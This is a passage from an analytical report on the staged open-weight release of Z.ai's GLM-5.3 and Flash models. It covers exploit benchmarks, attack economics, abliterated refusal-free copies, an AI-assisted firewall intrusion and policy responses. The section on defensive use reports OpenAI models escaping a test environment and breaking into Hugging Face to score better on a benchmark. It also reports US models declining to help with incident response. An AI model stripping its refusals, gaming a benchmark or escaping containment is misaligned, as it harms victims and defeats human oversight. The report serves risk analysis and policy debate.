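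Nobody has published Flash's success rate, but if it were 5%, for example, Flash would be the better buy. One attempt with GLM-5.3 has a 12% chance of producing an exploit. Nine attempts with Flash cost the same and would have a 37% chance of producing at least one.

The calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, which overstates what the cheaper model can do. If Flash lacks a skill that a particular exploit requires, the hundredth attempt will fail like the first. Repetition helps most with flaws that a model can only just exploit, where success depends on which approach it happens to try. The attacker also has to wait, since attempts that take eight hours each can run in parallel only with enough computing power or a hosting company that allows it.

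At these prices, human time can cost more than the model. Twenty minutes of a specialist's time at $100 an hour costs about $33, more than Flash's tokens cost in the Chrome experiment. The number of exploits an attacker can build from a list of known flaws may therefore depend more on how much supervision each one takes than on token costs.

### Running each model on one's own machines

An attacker who runs a model privately avoids being seen by a hosting company, but needs a machine with enough memory for the weights. Users can shrink a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which lowers its quality somewhat. Cornelißen's article *GLM-5.3* lists the file sizes of these smaller versions of the full model. The figures for Flash in the table are estimates that assume the same file size per parameter.

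| Version | GLM-5.3 | Flash (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest, with a clear loss of quality | 217 GB | about 90 GB |
| About 4 bits per parameter | 467 GB | about 200 GB |
| About 8 bits per parameter | 801 GB | about 340 GB |
| Uncompressed | 1,508 GB | about 640 GB |

A Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory costs a little over €10,000. Cornelißen calculates that it could barely load the 4-bit version of GLM-5.3, leaving little memory for the text the model is working on. Flash should fit at 8 bits, which loses much less quality, and still leave memory to spare. It should also run faster on the same machine because it uses less than half as many parameters for each token.

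Cornelißen thinks hardware is the real barrier to using the full model, and that Flash is the more interesting release for most teams because they can run it. He also doubts that releasing GLM-5.3 helped attackers much, since anyone who could afford the hardware could also have paid $20 for access through a provider. He is right about the cost, but a paying customer's requests still pass through the provider's filters. Flash lets many more people afford to run a model privately, including attackers and companies that don't want to send their code to anyone else.

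Changing a model takes more computing power than running it. Antipov reports that, in the same study as the Chrome experiment, Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to alter GLM-5.3's weights so that it accepted every harmful task in the test, with almost no loss of ability. The same method would presumably cost less on Flash, if it works there.

### Reasons to treat the two models differently

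Z.ai had a specific reason to worry about GLM-5.3, because it had measured a large jump in exploitation and could see that the model was well ahead of other open-weight models. Flash's coding scores didn't prove that it had made a similar jump, since Kimi K3 codes as well as GLM-5.3 but is not nearly as good at exploits. A developer that delayed every strong coding model for a long security review would delay many that turned out to add little risk. The strongest results from outside tests, including the discovery of unknown browser flaws, still come from the full model.

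But these reasons only suggest that Flash was weaker, and Z.ai could have tested whether it was. Releasing either model's weights is irreversible, and more people can afford to run Flash, modify it and make repeated attempts with it. A moderately lower success rate would not make Flash safer if attackers could make nine times as many attempts. Despite its gaps, the Chrome experiment makes it hard to believe that Flash was too weak at exploitation to be worth testing.

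Testing Flash would also have been fairly easy. Z.ai had already run the full model on all 41 ExploitBench tasks, according to the model card *GLM-5.3*, and the same token use on Flash costs about a ninth as much at the prices above. A score near Kimi K3's 32% would have given Z.ai a public reason to release Flash at once, while a score near 54% would have meant that the concerns behind the GLM-5.3 review also applied to Flash.

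## What was observed after the weights were public

By 6 September, nine days after Z.ai published the weights of the full GLM-5.3 model, Hugging Face had counted 410,074 downloads of it. Far fewer people probably have a working copy, because Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, and a company whose servers fetch the model at every restart can add many downloads on its own. At about 1.5 terabytes each, uncompressed, 410,074 complete copies would come to more than 600 petabytes in nine days.

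The page also listed 37 quantizations (compressed copies that fit smaller machines) and three finetunes (copies trained further). Compressing a model takes much less computing than training it further, which probably explains the difference. Neither count includes private copies.

### Copies without refusals

Some of the altered copies will answer almost any request. Their makers used abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. Several developers published abliterated versions of GLM-5.3 within days of the release, according to Anthropic's findings as summarized in *GLM-5.3*, an article from the Argentine web host Donweb.

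Flash has also been abliterated. The essay *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026), published on 4 September, nine days after Flash's release, links to an abliterated version from an organisation called DealignAI. On Z.ai's own service, Flash had refused to tell jyn how to build a pipe bomb. DealignAI reports a 0% refusal score for its version on HarmBench, a set of requests for help with cybercrime, biological weapons and other illegal acts.

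A HarmBench score measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, so it doesn't show that DealignAI's version of Flash is still as capable as the original. Anthropic's edit of the full model barely reduced its ability, so Flash may have lost little too. Donweb's article reports that Anthropic's edit cut refusals from over 90% to between 2% and 12% on three harmful-request tests, and that the first attempt took about 2,200 GPU hours.

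Publishing or downloading such a copy isn't an attack. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, have good reason to want a model that doesn't refuse. An attacker may not need one. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI used the ordinary GLM-5.3 to build attacks on Firefox and met no refusals from any provider, including Z.ai. They had described the work as a security exercise, but say their actions otherwise looked the same as a real attacker's.

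### Few reported attacks, and then October

On 6 October Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, published an essay called "The cyber risk discourse is broken". Lambert considered GLM-5.3 the first open model to reach the level that had made Claude Mythos Preview so alarming in April. Its weights had been public for more than five weeks, but Lambert wrote that "there's little public evidence that much has changed". Lambert thought that even a leak of Mythos Preview in April would have led to more incidents of a familiar kind rather than a new order of harm. Donweb's article, published the next day, also reports no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3.

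Two weeks later, on 21 October, the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind a large part of the web, released emergency fixes for two flaws together known as PHP2Shell. The flaws could let an attacker take over a server without logging in. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, describes operators around the world taking sites offline as a precaution, which doesn't establish that anyone had hacked them. AI had helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks and defenders test the fixes.

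Other critical disclosures, including one at the code-hosting company GitLab, led people to call the month "Black October". Lambert (2026) revisited the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on 30 October. Lambert largely stood by the earlier essay but was "nervous about it", and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. Lambert wrote that the trouble had so far mostly affected companies that run large digital products, and that public infrastructure had not gone down.

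Black October should not count against GLM-5.3 without further evidence. A rise in disclosed flaws means that people are finding more of them, and those people include defenders with access to stronger closed models. The trend also began before the release. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June that AI was already making cyber threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 seven weeks after that warning.

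### An attack in which investigators did find AI tools

One break-in that followed PHP2Shell shows what investigators can learn about an attacker's models. The Israeli security firm Dream observed it on 25 October, four days after the fixes came out, and suspects a group linked to China. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) gives the steps:

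1. The attacker used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find about 19,000 firewalls with exposed management pages.
2. A custom scanner got version information from about 5,000 of them.
3. Filtering by country and software version left 240 targets in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.
4. An automated program ran the PHP2Shell exploit against the list, together with a second exploit for the Linux kernel, and checked whether it had gained full control.

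The attacker took control of 25 servers, three of them in an environment affiliated with the US government, and then extracted passwords or other credentials. The PHP2Shell exploit was not a copy of any public exploit, and Dream thinks the attacker developed it independently for this brand of firewall.

Dream found Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code on the attacker's machines, along with an AI hacking platform called aiscan that the attacker had set up to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. Nearly 40 scripts also had the consistent structure and comments typical of AI-written code. The Hacker News doesn't mention a GLM model.

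This doesn't show which model wrote the exploit. Claude Code can run other companies' models, and Z.ai used it to run GLM-5.3 in all three of its cyber benchmarks, so an installed copy doesn't prove that the attacker used Claude or rule out GLM-5.3. The aiscan settings are better evidence because they name the models, but they show only what the attacker configured for that one platform. A script's style may suggest that an AI wrote it, but seldom identifies which one.

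Dream could report this much only because the attacker left the tools where investigators could recover them. An attacker who builds an exploit on their own computer with a downloaded model, and sends the victim only the finished code, leaves much less evidence. The victim's logs will record the exploit, but no provider will have a record of the conversation that produced it. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues more generally that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

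### How much the silence is worth

According to Donweb's article, Lambert also pointed out that public information links most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. Attackers may well use closed models more often, since these are stronger and easier to use. But the companies that host closed models can also see the abuse. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) explains that Anthropic screens requests automatically and can close accounts. Anthropic also publishes reports about attackers it has caught. Nobody can write the same kind of report about privately run copies of GLM-5.3, so closed models would appear in more of the published cases even if attackers used open and closed models equally often.

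By a rough calculation, a lack of public reports would be decent evidence against hundreds of attacks made with GLM-5.3 but poor evidence against dozens, if each attack had a 2% chance of leading, within two months, to a report that named the model. That 2% may be generous, because investigators would have to discover the attack, recover enough to identify the model, and publish in time. With 50 such attacks, there would still be a 36% chance of no report. With 200, the chance would fall to about 2%.

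Lambert's broader observation, that the world had not visibly changed, doesn't depend on identifying the model behind any attack. If criminals had started shutting down hospitals and power grids on an unprecedented scale in September, people would have noticed. The early record therefore counts against the most alarming prediction Lambert quotes, from the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos Preview in criminal or hostile state hands "would be an actual disaster". It is much weaker evidence about quiet data theft, because a successful attacker may go unnoticed for months.

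Two months is also a short time to expect results. Lambert notes that to use the Firefox exploit Epoch AI built, a hacker would still have to set up a malicious website, and people would have to visit it. The attack on each Firefox version used about $1,000 of computing, but Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on their Firefox research, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. They spent a similar amount on Chrome and failed to compromise it. Criminals who began with the August weights may have needed much of the autumn to get as far as Ament and colleagues did. According to Donweb's article, Lambert, who doesn't claim to be a cybersecurity expert, expects the real answer to take years.

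Even a confirmed case would not show how much difference the release had made. The group that attacked the firewalls already had access to Claude Code, DeepSeek and Kimi. If it had used GLM-5.3 instead, investigators could have attributed the attack to Z.ai's model, but the group might have compromised the same servers without it. An attack by people who had tried other models and failed would better show the release's effect, but investigators will rarely have the evidence to recognise one.

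### Defensive use

The best-known defensive use of a GLM model took place before GLM-5.3 was public. In July two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find information that would help them score better on a cybersecurity benchmark. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response, after leading US models had declined to help. An investigator has to give the model attack logs and malicious code and ask what they do, which a filter can easily misclassify as an attacker's request.

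Accounts of the episode vary in how much credit they give the model. Shen (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, says the model contained the attack. Wei (2026) goes further in the title of an opinion piece, *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after OpenAI had disclosed the breach. On that account, the model helped with the investigation and clean-up but can't have prevented the break-in.

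The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no provider can block, but weaker evidence for releasing GLM-5.3 in particular. Hugging Face needed a model that would do the work, and the older GLM-5.2 was enough even though it was poor at building exploits. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public.

Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code repositories for flaws, alongside the model, as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported in August. Z.ai runs OpenVuln itself, so maintainers could use it without the weights. If it finds flaws in public code, that is a benefit of the model more than of releasing the weights.

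SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) repeats Z.ai's figure of 2,436 for the number of vulnerabilities found, not fixed. That figure also dates from before the weights were public.

Ament and colleagues documented one case that led to a published fix. Their attacks on the most recent Firefox versions combined two flaws. GLM-5.3 had worked out the first from Mozilla's published fixes. The second, which got the attacks past Firefox's normal protections, was unpublished. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder.

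Anthropic likewise reported the unknown browser flaws that GLM-5.3 had found in its study to the browser's maker, according to Donweb's article.

Both teams set out to show how dangerous GLM-5.3 was, and in the process they reported flaws to a browser's maker to fix. If an attacker had found the second Firefox flaw first, they could have used it against any affected version without warning to Mozilla. How much the model helps defenders therefore depends heavily on who looks for flaws first and whether they report what they find.

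Published successes are also a skewed sample. Researchers and vendors have reason to announce a flaw they found and helped to fix, whereas a maintainer who spends a week on false alarms has little reason to write about it. Z.ai and Anthropic both benefit from a large count of vulnerabilities. Anthropic's staff say the restricted release of Mythos Preview led to the discovery of more than 10,000 in critical software. A fairer measure of GLM-5.3's value to defenders would be the number of flaws that maintainers confirmed and repaired, minus those they would have found anyway with GLM-5.2 or a closed model, weighed against the time lost to false reports.

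## How observers read Z.ai's release policy

Most public judgments of Z.ai's policy date from August, before outsiders had published any tests of GLM-5.3. Commentators were reacting to an announcement and a set of benchmark scores. Anthropic commented in September and two committees of the US House of Representatives in November, so they could also draw on outside results.

### A first for a Chinese lab

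The most favorable response came on launch day from Gabriel Wagner, the Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier Chinese lab publicly citing safety as a reason to delay weights. He told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that "open-weight risk management practices in China are becoming more sophisticated". Z.ai has now said publicly that a model's cyber capabilities can justify delaying its weights, so it will have to explain itself if it releases a similar model without a delay.

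Wagner also called the plan a kind of "Project Glasswing" with Chinese characteristics. Under Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work. Z.ai promised on X to start with a few launch partners and widen access "through a consistent and responsible process". Baptista and Chen think this wording echoes Anthropic's. But Glasswing partners kept their privileged access for months, while Z.ai's partners lost most of their advantage after two weeks.

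The main weakness of Wagner's assessment is that it dates from 14 August, when Wagner could judge only what Z.ai intended to do. Z.ai then published the weights without any results from the review, so outsiders can see that the company communicates about risk better than before, but they can't tell whether it also manages risk better.

### Criticism from Anthropic and OpenAI

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic write that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". They explain that Anthropic expected other models to acquire Mythos Preview's skills eventually, so it restricted that model to give defenders a head start. They say GLM-5.3's weak safeguards now significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but concede that defenders can benefit too.

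In Anthropic's own experiment, researchers removed nearly all of GLM-5.3's refusals with only about $4,400 of computing, which suggests that weak safeguards are not the main problem. Better refusal training would have stopped some amateurs but not a serious attacker. The criticism therefore applies mostly to publishing the weights at all, and more refusal training in August would not have answered it.

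On 17 August, three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in *The Defender's Window* that an open-weight model due at the end of the month "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The post does not name the model, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that the post links to Z.ai's launch page. Brockman did not ask Z.ai to withhold the weights. Most of the post advises defenders to use AI agents to scan their own systems, clear the backlog of known flaws, and get an AI tool for investigating break-ins ready before one happens.

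Both companies sell closed models that compete with Z.ai's. Brockman recommends OpenAI's products but acknowledges there are plenty of competitors to consider. Lawfare reported in July, citing a single anonymous Axios source close to the Trump administration, that leading AI labs or their allies lobby every three to five months for a ban on open-weight models. The companies' commercial interest is a good reason to check what they say about GLM-5.3, and CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute have since confirmed that the model is good at building exploits.

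OpenAI's record weakens Brockman's argument more than its commercial interest does. His post opens by presenting the break-in at Hugging Face as a preview of what attackers will soon be able to do. But OpenAI's models carried it out, and nobody had downloaded them. Brockman admits that OpenAI had underestimated their real-world cyber capabilities. The incident shows how capable such models have become, but it is poor evidence that open weights are the greater danger.

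### The case for open defence

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access that Mythos represents. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued advanced defensive tools should go to open-source developers and small security teams, rather than be controlled by a few closed-model providers. Z.ai backed this "open shield" argument by promising to audit some open-source projects, let defenders use the model, and build code auditing into ZCode, its programming tool.

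Clem Delangue of Hugging Face replied to Brockman on 20 August. He agreed that defenders needed to become much stronger, but wanted them to have open models as well as hosted ones (Delangue, 2026). He saw the real danger as unequal power, capabilities and resources between attackers and defenders. Hugging Face had reason to value open models after its experience in the July break-in.

Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web hosting company Vercel, also welcomed the model. Vercel's engineers had used GLM-5.3 to scan sites for bugs, and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* quotes Rauch as expecting it to be "a boon for defensive security work" because of its lower cost. His comment supports the case for cheap access more than the case for open weights, because Vercel tested the model before the weights were public.

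Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk*. This argument doesn't depend on cyber defence. High exploit scores don't refute it, since someone could accept more cyberattacks to keep a few companies from controlling AI. But it doesn't show that a lab has to publish weights within two weeks, because publishing them six months later would still limit concentration, though less effectively.

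*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, ends with "Keep the new models coming!" It suggests that the alarm over open-weight models may exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had not completed any exploits on ExploitBench. That evidence is now out of date. The newsletter was published before the GLM-5.3 weights were released, and outside testers have since seen GLM-5.3 complete exploits on the same benchmark.

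Nathan Lambert was already defending open models in April, when he wrote in *Interconnects* that the reaction to Mythos Preview was "misguided open-weight fearmongering" that lumped together too many unknowns. In August he called GLM-5.3 a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong cyber capabilities. By 6 October, according to Donweb's article *GLM-5.3*, he thought the lack of serious attacks publicly attributed to the model weakened the case for banning open models. He was less confident of this by the end of the month.

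Anthropic and Lambert both expect these skills to spread. Anthropic sees this as a reason to restrict them for as long as possible so that defenders can prepare, while Lambert thinks a ban on open models is the wrong response. How much a delay helps depends on what defenders would do with the extra time. If maintainers are already working through a long list of reported flaws, each additional month lets them repair more. But if companies mostly act only when an attack seems close, a longer delay may just postpone the work.

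Uren argued in June that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. That was premature because GLM-5.2, then among the best open-weight models, could complete almost no exploits, so the restrictions on closed models still kept that ability from most people. The argument became much stronger on 28 August.

### Whether Z.ai sorted the models by risk

A post from NYU Shanghai inferred that GLM-5.3's cyber skills triggered a delay and that Flash's did not. If so, Z.ai has something close to a risk-based policy, under which it measures each model and holds back only the more dangerous ones.

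The order of events fits this explanation, but Z.ai has never given it or published cyber scores for Flash that would support it. Anthropic's later Chrome experiment with Flash can't settle the question either, because it doesn't show what Z.ai knew in August.

Z.ai's earlier practice of letting people use models before it released the weights also makes the contrast less striking. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* dates GLM-5.2's launch for subscribers to 13 June, three days before Z.ai published the weights. The public could use Flash as the anonymous model Ox Alpha for six days before its weights came out. GLM-5.3 stands out because the interval was longer, at 14 days, and because Z.ai gave a safety reason for it.

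Z.ai could settle why it treated the two models differently by publishing the date and results of any exploit tests it ran on Flash before 26 August. Without them, it's equally plausible that the reason was how Z.ai was selling the models, with GLM-5.3 as a tool for cyber defence and Flash as a cheap model for everyday work.

### Commercial motives

On launch day, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea said that Z.ai "remains on a completely unsustainable commercial footing" and that growing use of AI agents will increase its running costs and losses, according to eWeek. Lea did not call the delay a marketing move, but Z.ai's financial pressure gave it a reason to welcome two weeks in which customers could not download its new flagship and run it without paying the company.

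Lambert came closer to a marketing explanation, but for an earlier release, GLM-5.2. Lambert thought Z.ai had hurried it out on a Saturday in June to take advantage of complaints that Anthropic was hostile to open science, and wrote in the same essay that Chinese labs had taken "every opportunity they have for easy marketing wins". Warning people in August that GLM-5.3 was dangerously good at hacking also meant telling customers that it was nearly as good as Mythos. There was already a market for that message in China. Baptista and Chen report that the security firm 360 had claimed in June that its own system, Tulongfeng, matched Mythos.

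Outside tests later found roughly the exploit skills that Z.ai had reported, so the warning had substance even if Z.ai was using it as an advertisement. Z.ai also published scores that put GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits. Z.ai's shares fell by nearly 4% on launch day, though one day's trading is weak evidence of the company's motives.

A release decision can also reflect both caution and marketing. The two-week delay did Z.ai little harm and brought it attention, so either a careful company or a publicity-seeking one could have chosen it. Holding the weights back for six months while customers moved to Kimi K3 would have been much stronger evidence that Z.ai put safety first.

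The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party offer a more political explanation in a joint report published on 20 November. They describe open-weight releases as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. They argue that developers attract users with low prices and then tighten the terms, and cite new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

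Z.ai's licences fit this account only partly. The GLM-5.3 licence treats very large hosting companies differently, but it requires them to pass a security review, not to negotiate a price. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT License, so users can keep running them for free whatever Z.ai does next. Users would depend on Z.ai only if they wanted its next model or built a business on its own service.

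### Two weeks against five months

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic say they worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine these into a complete attack. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, at the Trump administration's request, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* (2026).

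| Model | Start of restricted period | What the public received afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | No general release of this model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | Use through OpenAI's service, by 17 August at the latest |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August, for the weights | The weights, on 28 August |

GPT-5.6 Sol's restricted period lasted at most 52 days, since Brockman's post of 17 August describes the model as publicly available. OpenAI did not release the weights when the period ended, and it kept a separate check on sensitive work. Brockman tells security teams to apply for "Trusted Access for Cyber" to use GPT-Daybreak-Blue, a model for authorised defensive tasks. OpenAI can still refuse an applicant or close an account.

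The two US companies disagree about how many defenders should have access. In April, OpenAI argued against limiting such systems to a very small number of approved partners because "attackers will not wait." It proposed equipping trusted defenders more broadly and quickly. Its position is close to Z.ai's case for helping small security teams, but OpenAI wants to check who the defenders are first.

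The US government was also involved in the American restrictions. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people who said that by July the government was deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases. As far as the public record shows, Z.ai chose the terms and date of its release itself.

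Glasswing gave selected defenders 143 days with Mythos Preview before the public could download a model with similar exploit skills, while Z.ai's review of GLM-5.3 lasted 14 days. The shorter period was still of some use. Z.ai announced roughly when GLM-5.3's weights would come out, so Brockman could warn companies 11 days in advance. Nobody could give such a warning about Flash, because Z.ai announced the model and published its weights on the same day.

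Two weeks is also enough time for a lot of testing. Japan's AI Safety Institute needed about 74 hours to run GLM-5.3 on all 41 ExploitBench flaws, so a team could complete four such runs in that time, one after another. It could find a faulty set-up, as the institute did, and retest the model after changing its safeguards.

Organisations can also fix simple problems in that time. Brockman describes asking ChatGPT to check a personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. But the site was simple, and its only owner could approve every change immediately. Repairing a widely used program and getting thousands of organisations to install the new version takes much longer.

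Two weeks is far too short for that work. Security researchers commonly give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Ten days before the GLM-5.3 weights came out, Z.ai was still withholding the details of 98% of the flaws in its register. Even after Anthropic's much longer effort, most of the flaws it reported still had no known fix in early November. In April, Chmura expected attackers to increasingly exploit known flaws that users had not yet patched, and a two-week delay does little to make slow users update sooner.

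*Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 paper, proposes "selective openness" for advanced models instead of making them fully open or fully closed. Z.ai's plan had stages, but the last one gave everyone the same files as an immediate release would have. A more selective plan could have given vetted defenders the weights several months before the public. But small projects would have waited longer, and any one partner could have leaked the files.

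### How Washington and Beijing responded

In August Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, but two months later it had not banned Chinese ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of limits on government purchasing, technical defences and support for American open models. The defences target distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. As of 15 October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, over distillation, though Zhipu was already on the list for other reasons.

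The House report of 20 November calls GLM-5.3 Zhipu's newest open-weight model. It relies on test results from Anthropic and CAISI, and stresses how cheaply anyone can remove the model's safeguards. The committees conclude that Washington can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

The committees' report cites break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October as its example of actual harm. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This supports a general concern about Chinese open models but is not evidence about GLM-5.3. The committees' recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models US organisations are running, and sharing information about threats.

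China's government proposed new export controls on 16 October. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, and does not name GLM-5.3. The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine, so it may have little to do with Z.ai.

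The proposal would not affect the GLM-5.3 weights, because it exempts technology already public through open-source releases, but it could affect a future model. The draft covers restricted technology that a company sends abroad for local use, but not technology that people abroad use over the internet through an app or API. If the ministries decided that uploading new weights counts as sending technology abroad, Z.ai might need permission to publish another model that is good at finding flaws, but could keep selling access to foreigners without permission. The government had not issued a final list when EconoTimes reported on the draft, and the public had until 15 November to comment.

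### Z.ai's next models

Z.ai had little opportunity to repeat its review in the following months. On 22 November, 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026) described a lull of more than three months in Chinese model releases. 快科技 expected Z.ai to replace GLM-5.3 the following week with GLM-5.4, which would have more than 700 billion parameters. Z.ai was already testing a preview with a small group of users. Companies routinely test previews before a launch, so this doesn't show that Z.ai was conducting another safety review.

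A larger model, GLM-5.5, is delayed, but the reported reasons are unrelated to its cyber skills. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) reports that Z.ai had planned to release it in November but was now aiming for the end of the year. It adds that new US restrictions, including a rule that makes it harder for Chinese labs to rent US chips abroad, could push the launch into 2027. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the delay, but both articles rely on Reuters, so neither independently confirms the other.

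These delays are therefore not further examples of the August policy. For a second example, Z.ai would have to test a new model's cyber skills before publishing the weights and let the results affect the release. It would not necessarily have to delay the model. Publishing low exploit scores and releasing the weights the same day would be better evidence of a risk-based policy than another two-week delay without published results.
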